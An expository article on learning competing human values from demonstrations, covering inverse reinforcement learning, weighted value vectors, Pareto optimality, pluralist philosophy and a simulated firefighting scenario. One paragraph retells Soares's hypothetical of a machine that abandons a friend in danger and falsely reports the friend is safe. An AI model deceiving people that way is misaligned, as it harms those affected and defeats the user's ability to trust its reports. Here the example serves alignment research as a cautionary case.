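# Inferring Competing Human Values from Demonstrations in Simulated Domains

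## Learning values from what people do

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people care about, and how much, from what they do. A value, here and in most of the technical literature, is an abstract aim that guides behaviour. Values can conflict. For example, a firefighter outside a burning block of flats may know that people are inside but not how many, and have no reliable floor plan. The firefighter can go in now or first find out what is inside. Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) built a simulated fire around choices like this in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*. The conflict in their simulation is between professionalism, which means following safe procedure, and proximity, which means responding fast to save the people affected.

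Suppose the firefighter goes in. This person may value proximity more than professionalism, but there are other possible explanations. The firefighter might put procedure first and wrongly believe that the fire is small, or might think safe procedure allows immediate entry when somebody is shouting from a window, and so see no conflict. The firefighter might also have panicked. Because one choice rules out very little, researchers collect many choices and assume a good deal about the person who makes them.

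### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a snapshot of whatever matters at one moment (how fierce the fire is, say, and how many people are still inside), and a set of actions. A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to each action in each state. A policy is a rule for acting: it gives an action for every state, or a probability for every action. When somebody follows a policy for a while, the result is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions:

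$$\tau = ((s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n))$$

The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, so it may include a step with low reward if that leads to higher rewards later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. In its simplest form, the learner is given the states, actions and transitions, along with some trajectories, and searches for the reward that the person behind them was maximising. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the person was maximising some reward, and even where that assumption holds, many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

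A single reward also combines all the values into one number. If a learner finds that going in is worth 0.7 to this firefighter, nobody can tell how much of the 0.7 comes from the people inside and how much from the rulebook. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the single number with a vector that has one entry per value. Each entry is an alignment score, which measures how far the action promotes or harms that value. In the simulated fire, a firefighter who knows little about the building and stops to learn more scores +1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity. Adding up each value's scores along a trajectory gives the trajectory's alignment with that value.

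A person's weights turn the vector back into one number. For person $j$, with weights that sum to one,

$$R_j(s,a) = w_{\text{prof}}\,R_{\text{prof}}(s,a) + w_{\text{prox}}\,R_{\text{prox}}(s,a)$$

With equal weights, stopping to learn more is worth 0.25. It is worth −0.2 to a firefighter who puts 0.8 on proximity, though even that firefighter might stop if a safer rescue afterwards made up for the delay. Once the weights are fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again, with one reward. Keeping the vector allows the weights to change from one firefighter to the next while the scores stay the same.

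### Finding the values, giving them meaning, weighing them

The first step is to decide which values belong in the vector. Each value then needs a concrete meaning in the domain, given by alignment scores, and the full set of these scores is the grounding. Once the values are grounded, one can ask how a particular person ranks trajectories when all the values are taken together. That ranking is the person's value system, and the weights represent it. Discussions of "learning human values" often treat these three tasks as one, although evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

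In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide what they call value inference into identification (which values matter in this context?), estimation (how does each person prioritise them?) and aggregation (what would a consensus for the whole society look like?). They are interested in behaviour because they argue that people who answer direct questions about their priorities give incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not match what they do in real life. But they are not much more confident about behaviour on its own, because people often weigh their values without noticing it, and a record of actions may not show which value motivated them. They would also use the reasons people give for their actions, and would have people reflect on what the machine has inferred about them.

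Humans still do most of the work of identifying values. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, Axies, and found that it yields values more specific to a context than the general lists do, regardless of who applies it. But a small group of experts identifies the values, and the people whose values are at stake contribute only the text that the experts read. For the fire, Osman and colleagues chose professionalism and proximity after consulting members of the Catalan Fire Brigade.

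The scheme doesn't account for people meaning different things by the same value, as Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal distribution of the workload, so two people who both rank fairness first may want opposite things. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose inferred value system looks very different from everyone else's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the machine may have misread her behaviour. It is just as likely that she means something else by "safety", a possibility that doesn't fit neatly into any of their steps.

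An example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows how meaning and weight depend on each other. A driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower one on the highway. On efficiency, measured by travel time, the city route scores −1.8 and the highway −2.1. On sustainability, measured by fuel, they score −2.0 and −1.2. These four scores are the grounding. If efficiency matters twice as much to the driver as sustainability, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the overall scores are −1.87 for the city route and −1.80 for the highway. The driver takes the highway, even though the city route is better on efficiency, the value the driver cares about more.

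An observer who concluded that the driver puts sustainability first would be wrong. With these scores, the choice shows only that the weight on efficiency is below about 0.73. The weight also depends on how the scores are scaled. If fuel is counted in units half the size, the sustainability scores double, and the same driver has weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with a given list of value labels and learn the grounding and each person's value system. They assume that people in a society roughly agree on what each value means in the domain but differ in how they weigh it. They think this is reasonable for values such as autonomy and beneficence in medicine. Whether it holds for a fire brigade would have to be tested. Osman and colleagues remark that professionalism usually suggests sticking to standard procedures, but it can also include staying composed and communicating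 well.

The phrase "value learning" has a wider use. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asks how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intend. His worry is about superintelligent systems, but the reasoning applies to small ones too. Nobody can write a formal rule by hand for recognising a cat in a video, so engineers train a recogniser on labelled examples. Perhaps a machine could learn values in the same way, from outcomes labelled by how good they are. Soares then retells a parable about a classifier that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. All the tank pictures had been taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness.

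A grounding can go wrong if every trajectory that the experts rate as professional also happens to be slow, because a learner may then score trajectories highly for being slow.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The learner's evidence consists of demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that someone chose by acting on their value system, such as a firefighter going in or staying out. A comparison is a judgement that one trajectory serves a value or value system better than another. The person judging need not have acted, and both trajectories may be bad.

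Demonstrations don't show how someone ranks the actions they never choose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with one state and three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If someone always picks $a$, any reward that puts $a$ above the other two explains this perfectly, whether it ranks $b$ above $c$ or $c$ above $b$. Similarly, watching a firefighter who always checks the building first doesn't show an observer whether it would be better to rush in or to fight the fire from outside when checking is impossible. This matters because the best option is often unavailable in emergencies.

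A comparison of $b$ with $c$ fills the gap directly. It can also isolate a single value, which a demonstration can hardly do, since people act on all their values at once. An expert can say that one trajectory was more professional while thinking the other was the right thing to do. For this reason, the paper on drivers and firefighters uses comparisons to learn the grounding and demonstrations to learn the weights. In the paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons for both. Each person says which of two trajectories they prefer overall and which better serves each value.

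However, comparing two recorded rescues is more like filling in a questionnaire than fighting a fire, so Liscio and colleagues' objection to hypothetical answers applies here as well. Demonstrations have the advantage of showing what people actually did.

### Copying is a different goal

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to recorded states and actions, so a machine can learn to act like a firefighter without learning anything about what firefighters value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward whose optimal policy imitates the expert. It distinguishes two measures of success: how closely the learner's trajectories resemble the expert's, and how close the learned reward is to the true one.

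A machine can match an expert's trajectories without learning the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. So good imitation is weak evidence that a machine has learned what the expert cares about, even when the machine used inverse reinforcement learning.

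Learning a reward is useful mainly because circumstances change. A policy cloned from demonstrations of fires in blocks of flats offers little guidance in a hospital full of patients who cannot walk. A reward can still rank the options there, provided that its scores make sense in a hospital. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a four-legged robot that uses a learned reward for foot placement to plan its steps on different terrain. The same survey advises asking whether the policy or the reward is the more compact description of the behaviour, and in some tasks it is the policy.

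Copying also has a limit. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a machine that knew what people care about could in principle do better by them than they do themselves. This matters for a training simulator because a fire brigade that wants to show recruits a better way through a fire needs more than a copy of what they already do.

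### From one hidden reward to named values

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem for Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms for it. Two require the expert's entire policy, while the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all an observer of real people will ever have. The paper proposes using inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. Neither use requires naming any values.

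Soares thought inverse reinforcement learning might be a start towards machines that do what their operators mean, but he saw a gap in it, because the preferences people reveal under false beliefs are a poor guide to their values. Suppose a person asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, spends what it saved on making the person's life nicer, and reports that the friend is safe. Judging by what they can see, the person may well prefer this to an honest rescue, but they would not if they knew the truth. The firefighter who misjudges the size of the fire is a smaller example of the same problem.

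A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes a game in which the person and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The human can sometimes get more reward by teaching the robot, even if that means doing the task less well while teaching.

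In one of their examples, a person values paperclips at $\theta$ each and staples at $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.52, the person acting alone does best by making two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that started with no idea of $\theta$ and sees two paperclips will estimate $\theta$ at around 0.75 and make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to the person, while the mixed batch would have been worth 50. Had the person made one of each, worth 0.04 less, the robot would have made the mixed batch. The person's best choice when acting alone misleads the robot because it shows which good the person prefers but not how slight the preference is.

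Professionalism is harder to define than a number of paperclips or staples, which anyone can count. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning produces no representation of what any specific value means, and that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to named values. Work of the past few years has tried to supply that link, so that a system can tell a trainee that going in early served proximity but was less professional. The people who supply the evidence must do more under this approach, because they now have to judge trajectories value by value. The approach also requires a model of how people decide. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that humans may not reason with weighted sums, as their model does, and they describe it as a hypothesis that these sums reproduce human decisions well enough. The firefighters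 and drivers in their experiments are simulated by programs.

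## What it means for two values to conflict

Two values conflict in a situation when no available policy is best on both. To put this exactly, write $V_i^{\pi}$ for the total alignment with value $i$ that a person can expect from following policy $\pi$. There is no conflict if some policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$V_i^{\pi^*} \ge V_i^{\pi} \quad \text{for every value } i \text{ and every available policy } \pi$$

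and there is a conflict if no policy does. One person can face a conflict alone, with nobody else to disagree with. Conflict is also the normal state of affairs. A policy that is optimal for all objectives rarely exists, as Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir observe in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran the simulated fire with different weights on professionalism and proximity, and their results show how much the two values conflict. A simulated firefighter that weights only professionalism averages 4.89 on professionalism and 2.91 on proximity. One that weights only proximity averages 4.26 on professionalism and 3.51 on proximity. Firefighters with mixed weights score in between, and none reaches both 4.89 on professionalism and 3.51 on proximity. The conflict is fairly mild, since moving from the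 first extreme to the second lowers the professionalism score by about 13% and raises the proximity score by about 21%.

Under this definition, whether two values conflict depends on which options are available. If a second crew arrives, one crew can check the building while the other goes in, and the conflict may disappear even though nobody's values have changed.

A firefighter who hesitates at the door may lack a fact rather than face a conflict between values. If the only doubt is whether anyone is still inside, a reliable answer would make one option best for both professionalism and proximity. *Value Pluralism* (Mason, 2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that some conflicts come from ignorance and would arise even if there were only one value. In practice, ignorance and value conflict are hard to separate because finding out takes time. Stopping to learn more serves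 professionalism but harms proximity, so ignorance about the building creates a real conflict that a good floor plan would have prevented.

Two values conflict when no option is best on both, which can happen even when people agree on every score. Disagreement about what a value means is a different problem. Two officers may interpret professionalism differently, yet each may find that one option is best on both professionalism and the other value by their own scores, in which case neither faces a conflict.

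### Adding up the values

The most common way to settle a conflict is to pick the option with the highest weighted sum. For the driver choosing between the city centre and the highway, weights of 2 and 1 give the same ranking as 2/3 and 1/3, because only the ratio of the weights matters.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, weights 2 and 1 | Total with sustainability scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
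| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −4.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −4.8 |

As before, the highway has the higher weighted total despite being worse on the more important value. It scores 0.3 lower on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability, so its total is higher as long as the weight on efficiency is less than about 2.67 times the weight on sustainability.

The last column shows what goes wrong if we double the size of the fuel unit without adjusting the weights. The sustainability scores halve and the city route wins, although the cars burn as much fuel as before. A weight is a rate of exchange between two scales, so two people's weights are comparable only if both people use the same scales.

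Weighted sums are popular partly for a mathematical reason. Over a whole trajectory,

$$\sum_t \big(w_1R_1(s_t,a_t)+w_2R_2(s_t,a_t)\big)=w_1\sum_t R_1(s_t,a_t)+w_2\sum_t R_2(s_t,a_t)$$

so weighing the values at every step gives the same result as weighing the totals at the end. This is why standard algorithms for a single reward still work. A rule such as "neither total may fall below 3" lacks this property, because whether a step is acceptable depends on what has already happened.

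A weighted sum strongly assumes that, for any person, enough of one value always makes up for a loss on another, provided both weights are above zero. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also rule out negative weights, so their model can represent a person who is indifferent to a value but not one who wants to harm it.

Some philosophers think a total leaves something out. Value pluralists, unlike monists, hold that there are several distinct values that don't reduce to a single one. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, two pluralists whom Mason discusses, argue that it can be rational to regret a choice even when it was right. Such regret is puzzling if the better option simply contained more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka replies on the monists' behalf that someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person, when they could have given five to another, can sensibly regret that the second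 person got none. Whichever side is right, the 0.3 lost on efficiency can't be recovered from the driver's total of −5.4, which is another reason to keep the vector of separate scores.

### The Pareto front

Some policies can be ruled out without assigning weights to the values. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of three policies that score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values. The second policy dominates the first because it scores higher on both values. The second and third are Pareto-optimal because each is better than the other on one value.

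Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues informally define a policy as Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves on it for *all* objectives, which is slightly too weak. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, call this property weak Pareto optimality and show how it differs from Pareto optimality with two options that score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). Nothing beats the first option on both values, but nobody who cares at all about the second value would choose it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the strict definition in the formal account of their protocols.

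Ruth Chang challenges even dominance, arguing that adding pleasure to a life, with everything else unchanged, can make the life worse by unbalancing it. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance must then be another value, on which the life with more pleasure scores lower. Their reply preserves the principle, but it means we can rely on dominance only as far as we can rely on the list of values. If the list for the fire omits a value, a policy that looks dominated may be the right one.

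Weights are used to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies, of which one version of the simulated fire has 50. If every weight is above zero, the policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies don't have the highest sum for any weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the policies that have the highest sum for some weights. The term has a slightly different meaning in geometry, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out, so "the convex part of the front" is a safer name.

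Three invented policies for a fire are enough to show the gap:

| Policy | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything before going in | 10 | 0 |
| Go in at once | 0 | 10 |
| Quick check, then go in | 4 | 4 |

The quick check is Pareto-optimal because each of the other two options is worse on one value. Let $w$ be the weight on professionalism and $1-w$ the weight on proximity. The other two options then total $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, while the quick check totals 4. One of the other two totals is always at least 5, so the quick check never has the highest total. If it scored (6, 6) instead, it would have the highest total for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and would belong to the convex part.

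A firefighter who always makes the quick check is behaving sensibly, but a learner based on weighted sums cannot explain this. It will either fit the behaviour badly or model the choice as an error.

Randomising closes the gap on average. A firefighter who tosses a fair coin between the two extreme policies expects (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Qiu and colleagues prove that weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) likewise equates the front with its convex part when policies may be random. But (5, 5) is only an average over many fires. Each fire ends in (10, 0) or (0, 10), so a brigade that wants a decent result on both values every time has good reason to prefer the quick check.

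Even with random policies, weights can be a poor guide to behaviour. In another example from Qiu and colleagues, one action scores (0.2, 0.8) and another (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two has a weighted total of 0.5, so any behaviour is optimal. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, only the second action is optimal. Someone inferring weights from this choice would learn almost nothing about how strongly a person prefers the first value, because a slight preference and an overwhelming one produce the same behaviour.

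Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarization. This formula multiplies a policy's shortfall from the best attainable score on each value by that value's weight, then keeps the larger result. The policy with the smallest result is selected. With both weights at one half, the quick check falls short by 6 on each value and gets 3, while each extreme falls short by 10 on one value and gets 5, so the quick check is selected. The formula can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or not, but it lacks the step-by-step addition that makes weighted sums convenient.

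### Other rules, and two tests from the fire service

Fire services have written rules for conflicts of this kind. In *Rules of Engagement for Firefighter Survival*, the International Association of Fire Chiefs tells crews not to risk their lives for lives or property that cannot be saved, to take limited risk for savable property, and to take "vigilant and measured" risk for savable lives. The fire department of Sierra Vista, Arizona, more bluntly tells its crews to risk their lives a lot for savable lives, a little for savable property, and not at all for what is already lost.

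These rules suggest two tests for any way of settling conflicts. First, it should never trade a firefighter's life for property. The IAFC's *Rules of Engagement for Incident Commanders* states that "no building is worth the life of a firefighter". Second, it should favour attempting a rescue in which the firefighter has, say, a 1% chance of dying and an 80% chance of saving four people who will otherwise die, since the rules quoted above clearly favour going in.

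A weighted sum handles the rescue easily. The expected gain is 3.2 lives and the expected loss is 0.01, so the crew stays out only if a rescuer's life counts more than 320 times as much as an occupant's. The property principle is harder to capture, because enough buildings will outweigh a firefighter's life at any finite weight. One could set that weight at 10,000 buildings, more than any ordinary fire will threaten. In such a fire, a certain death for property then never comes out ahead, and a crew may still enter for one savable building when the risk of death is below 1 in 10,000.

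A fire service that sends crews in 10,000 times, each time with just under a 1 in 10,000 risk of a death, should expect about one death, even though each entry looks a lot like "limited risk". Any rule that lets crews take any risk to save property trades lives for property in this statistical sense, and the IAFC's rules allow some risk. Taken literally, the principle against trading lives for property would forbid interior firefighting wherever only a building is at stake.

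The simulated fire has a further problem with this test. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues score any step that incapacitates the firefighter at −1 on both values. Because the weights sum to one, the step's total is −1 whatever the weights are. Trying to contain a fire that is already out gets the same score, although incapacitation is worse in the long run because it ends the trajectory. No choice of weights can make the firefighter's survival count for more. A brigade that wanted an absolute rule protecting the firefighter would have to change the grounding or add a value.

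**Strict priority** ranks the values and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. The philosopher James Griffin calls the underlying relation "trumping", meaning that any amount of the higher value beats any amount of the lower one. This rule passes the property test in its literal form, since no number of buildings can outrank a life. But it also forbids taking a one-in-a-billion risk of death to save a hospital full of equipment. It does badly on the rescue whichever group's safety comes first. If the crew's does, a 1% risk keeps them out, and the four people die. If the occupants' does, the crew goes in at a 99% risk of death to give one person a 1% chance of survival. Putting all lives into a single top-ranked value gives a sensible answer, but only because the crew then adds up expected lives within that value.

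A **minimum threshold** sets a floor or a ceiling on one value, and the other values determine the choice among the options that meet it. The IAFC explains "limited" risk this way, as a line beyond which commanders may not expose firefighters to unsafe conditions. This fits the property case better than strict priority does, because it leaves room for small risks. In the rescue, the decision depends on where the line is. With a ceiling of 2%, the crew goes in. But they would also go in at a risk of 1.9% for a slim chance of saving one person, and stay out at 2.1% when they could almost certainly save four. Few officers would defend both decisions. There may also be fires in which no option meets every threshold, and then a second rule is needed to choose among them.

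**Duties and reasons** offer another account of conflict. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought there are several basic duties with no common basis, each of which holds unless another overrides it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds a learning agent along similar lines. She argues that numerical rewards for outcomes tend to commit a machine to judging actions purely by their consequences. Her agent uses default rules to derive obligations from facts. In her example, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It has a reason to rescue anyone in the water and a reason not to push anyone off the bridge. When it cannot meet both obligations, it follows the rule with higher priority. It learns the order of priority from a judge who corrects it case by case.

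The property principle is easy to write as such a rule: if only property is at stake, do not sacrifice anyone. The agent can also give its reason, which it could not do with only a total of −5.4. The rescue case shows a weakness, because the priority order ranks kinds of duty without accounting for how much is at stake. If rescue outranks the crew's safety when the risk to the crew is 1%, it also does so at 90%. One could add a condition such as "the risk is low", but somebody would again have to choose a threshold. Dargasz suggests that future work could use expected outcomes to set priorities. She also accepts that an agent that ranks rescue first, and pushes somebody off the bridge to reach a drowning person, is arguably reasoning soundly, though many people would see that as a reason to doubt the ranking.

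With **weights that change with context**, values are still summed, but their weights depend on the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues imagine a driver who generally puts efficiency first but favours sustainability in densely populated areas. One can read Sierra Vista's three lines in the same way, with a high weight on the crew's safety when only property is at stake and a lower one when people can still be saved. This approach passes the rescue test and does as well on property as an ordinary weighted sum with a very high weight on life. Chang defends a philosophical version in which values such as prudence and morality have no fixed weights, and the circumstances of the choice determine how heavily each one counts.

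Context-dependent weights are too flexible. If every fire has its own context, some set of weights will fit almost any behaviour. A change in the weights is also hard to distinguish from a change in the scores. If a driver cares more about fuel in a crowded district, sustainability may weigh more there, or burning fuel there may be worse for sustainability because more people breathe the fumes. Tripling the weight and tripling the score have the same effect on the total, so researchers cannot tell from the driver's choices which explanation is right. They have to decide by other means whether the context changes the person's priorities or the meaning of the value.

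None of these rules does best on both tests on its own. The weighted sum works better than its reputation suggests, provided the weights are extreme enough and the stakes stay within a known range. In the fire service, the main alternative is probably a combination of hard limits that depend on what can still be saved and a rough weighing of risks within those limits.

### When values share no scale

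All of this assumes that professionalism and proximity, or lives and buildings, can be put on one scale, which many pluralists doubt. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, starts from the idea that incommensurable items "lack a common measure", but warns that philosophers use the word for a jumble of loosely related ideas. A modest one is that there is no unit for saying *how much* better one option is than another. A stronger one, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025) adopt as their definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is that neither option is better and they aren't equally good.

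The main argument for the stronger claim uses small improvements. In Joseph Raz's example, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the careers are not equal, and yet neither is better. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because either two totals are equal or one is higher.

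Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Perhaps one career is better and we don't know enough to see it. John Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which career is better. Chang thinks the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Broome's view is the easiest to combine with weights. Suppose the driver's weight on efficiency is between 2 and 3.5 times the weight on sustainability, and nothing about the driver makes the ratio more precise. The highway wins at a ratio of 2 and the city route at 3.5. If the city route becomes slightly faster, so that it scores −1.75 on efficiency, the ratio at which the two routes tie falls from 2.67 to about 2.29. That is still inside the range, so the improvement doesn't settle which route is better, as in Raz's example. This suggests that a learner should sometimes report a range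 of weights, even with unlimited data.

Raz has another argument, which more precise measurement would not answer. If someone is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month, they will probably be indignant, and raising the offer won't help. For Raz, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion. Similarly, a fire chief who insists that no building is worth a firefighter's life may mean that the job rules out comparing the two at all. If so, a learner that equates a firefighter's life with 10,000 buildings misrepresents the chief's values, even if it predicts every order the chief gives.

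The usual reply, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rely on as a hypothesis, is that the weights only have to reproduce people's choices. Griffin offers a philosophical basis for it, arguing that a scale for comparing values doesn't require one supreme value that they all contain. In his view, people can rank options by what the options are like, and the numbers then summarise the rankings. Williams similarly dismissed as "utterly baseless" the assumption that people can weigh two considerations only if the two have a third in common.

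The reply is good within limits, and it is testable. It fails if people's choices don't fit any weights, as with the firefighter who prefers the quick check. It also fails if their choices form a cycle. Raz's musician might turn down the legal career, later give up music for a slightly worse legal career, and see nothing wrong with either decision. A weighted sum would have to rank music at least as high as the better legal career and no higher than the worse one, which is impossible. Broome would say that the second decision is fine if the musician has repudiated the first, but a learner with one fixed set of weights can't represent that change of mind.

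Some pluralists would not expect a formula to exist. Thomas Nagel appeals to practical wisdom, a judgement that shows itself in individual decisions over time and that nobody can fully state as general principles. Mason objects that this can make judgement look like magical vision. If Nagel is right, demonstrations by experienced people would be the best evidence available for learning values, but weights fitted to them would be only a summary of the cases observed so far.

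This limits how far one can trust weights even when they reproduce someone's choices. Suppose a learner watches a chief accept small risks to firefighters when buildings can be saved, and infers that the chief values one life as much as 10,000 buildings. That ratio may be correct for every fire the chief has attended. If a wildfire then threatens 12,000 empty homes, the same weights favour sacrificing a firefighter to save them, but the learner has no evidence that the chief would agree.

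## How a correct sequence of actions is defined in a simulated fire

The designers of a simulated fire write its rules and decide how far each action serves each value. Every sequence of actions therefore has a known score, and researchers can compare what a learner infers with what the designers wrote. They have no such check on a real fire chief, because nobody can look up whether the chief truly values one firefighter's life as much as 10,000 buildings. The simulated fire in which professionalism conflicts with proximity is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that the "correct" rescue depends partly on choices that have little to do with firefighting, such as how to count time.

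### The fire and the firefighter

In the scenario of Osman and colleagues, the fire has already spread beyond the place where it began, and a single simulated firefighter has to deal with it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the situation at any moment with five variables:

| Variable | Possible values | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fire intensity | none, low, moderate, high, severe | moderate |
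| People still inside | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | ready, not ready | not ready |
| Visibility | good, poor | poor |
| Firefighter's health | perfect, slightly injured, moderately injured, incapacitated | perfect |

The simulation has 400 possible states (5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4). Later papers replace visibility with the firefighter's knowledge of the situation, which can improve with clearer air or an updated floor plan. An episode ends when the fire is out and nobody remains inside, or when the firefighter is incapacitated.

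In each state the firefighter chooses one of five actions:

| Action | Effect | Risk to the firefighter |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | Brings out one person | Costs one level of health if visibility is poor, the equipment is not ready and the fire is moderate or worse |
| Contain | Lowers the fire by one level | None |
| Suppress aggressively | Lowers the fire by two levels | Costs one level of health if the fire is moderate or worse and either visibility is poor or the equipment is not ready |
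| Prepare equipment | Makes the equipment ready | None |
| Assess and plan | Makes visibility good | None |

In a severe fire, evacuating and suppressing also leave the equipment unready. The rules are deterministic. The fire never grows, and only the firefighter can get hurt, no matter how long the people inside wait.

### The scores and where they come from

Each action has an alignment score between −1 and 1 for each value:

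| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 1 − 0.2 × fire level, minus 0.1 if visibility is *good* | 1 |
| Contain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress, equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Suppress, equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Assess and plan | 1 | −0.5 |

Evacuating somebody never scores below zero on professionalism. Incapacitation scores −1 on both values, and so do pointless actions: evacuating an empty building, fighting a fire that is already out, preparing equipment that is ready, or assessing when visibility is already good. The deduction for assessing in good visibility is almost certainly a mistake, but the published results depend on it.

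Osman and colleagues chose these numbers themselves. They had no data on how firefighters' actions relate to values, so they relied on specialists and consulted members of the Catalan Fire Brigade. They mention that the scores could instead be learned from observed behaviour, but such data are scarce in firefighting. They don't explain why containing a fire is worth 0.8 rather than 0.7. The numbers are best understood as the designers' interpretation of what a brigade expects, made with a good deal of freedom.

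The scores rate each action in its context, regardless of its outcome. This is sensible, because a training system that judged only results would reward a recruit who ran into a collapsing building and happened to survive, even though doing so was unprofessional. But the designers apply this idea oddly. Injuries carry no penalty unless they incapacitate the firefighter, although Osman and colleagues count firefighter safety as part of professionalism. For example, the first evacuation from the starting state scores 0.4 on professionalism and 1 on proximity, and the injury it causes the firefighter affects neither score.

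Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reuse nearly the same table but attach a different moral theory to it. They call their model fundamentally consequentialist, meaning that it evaluates options by the good they produce.

### From actions to protocols

Fire services write protocols that tell their members what to do in difficult situations. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues represent a protocol as a function $\pi(a,s)$ that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every action $a$ in every state $s$. An action is forbidden if its number is 0 and obligatory if it is 1. If the number is in between, the action is permitted and recommended to that degree. The number is also the probability that someone following the protocol will take the action, so a protocol is mathematically the same as a policy.

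To score a protocol, one first scores the trajectories it leads to. For one value with scores $R$, the alignment of a trajectory is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{n}\gamma^{i}R(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set it to 0.7, so the first action has a weight of 1, the second 0.7, the third 0.49 and the eighth about 0.08. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. A protocol's alignment is the average over all the trajectories it can produce, weighted by their probabilities. In this fire, a protocol that always prescribes a single action produces only one trajectory, so the average is easy to calculate.

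A protocol counts as correct if it is Pareto-optimal. This standard requires very little agreement about priorities, only that everybody rejects a dominated protocol.

An algorithm called Pareto multi-objective value iteration finds the scores of these protocols. Ordinary value iteration stores the best total still achievable from each state and repeatedly updates it using the totals stored for the possible next states. The multi-objective version stores a set of score pairs for each state and discards the dominated ones. For the starting state, it found 50 pairs, each belonging to a Pareto-optimal protocol. A decision-maker then looks at the scores and picks one of the 50.

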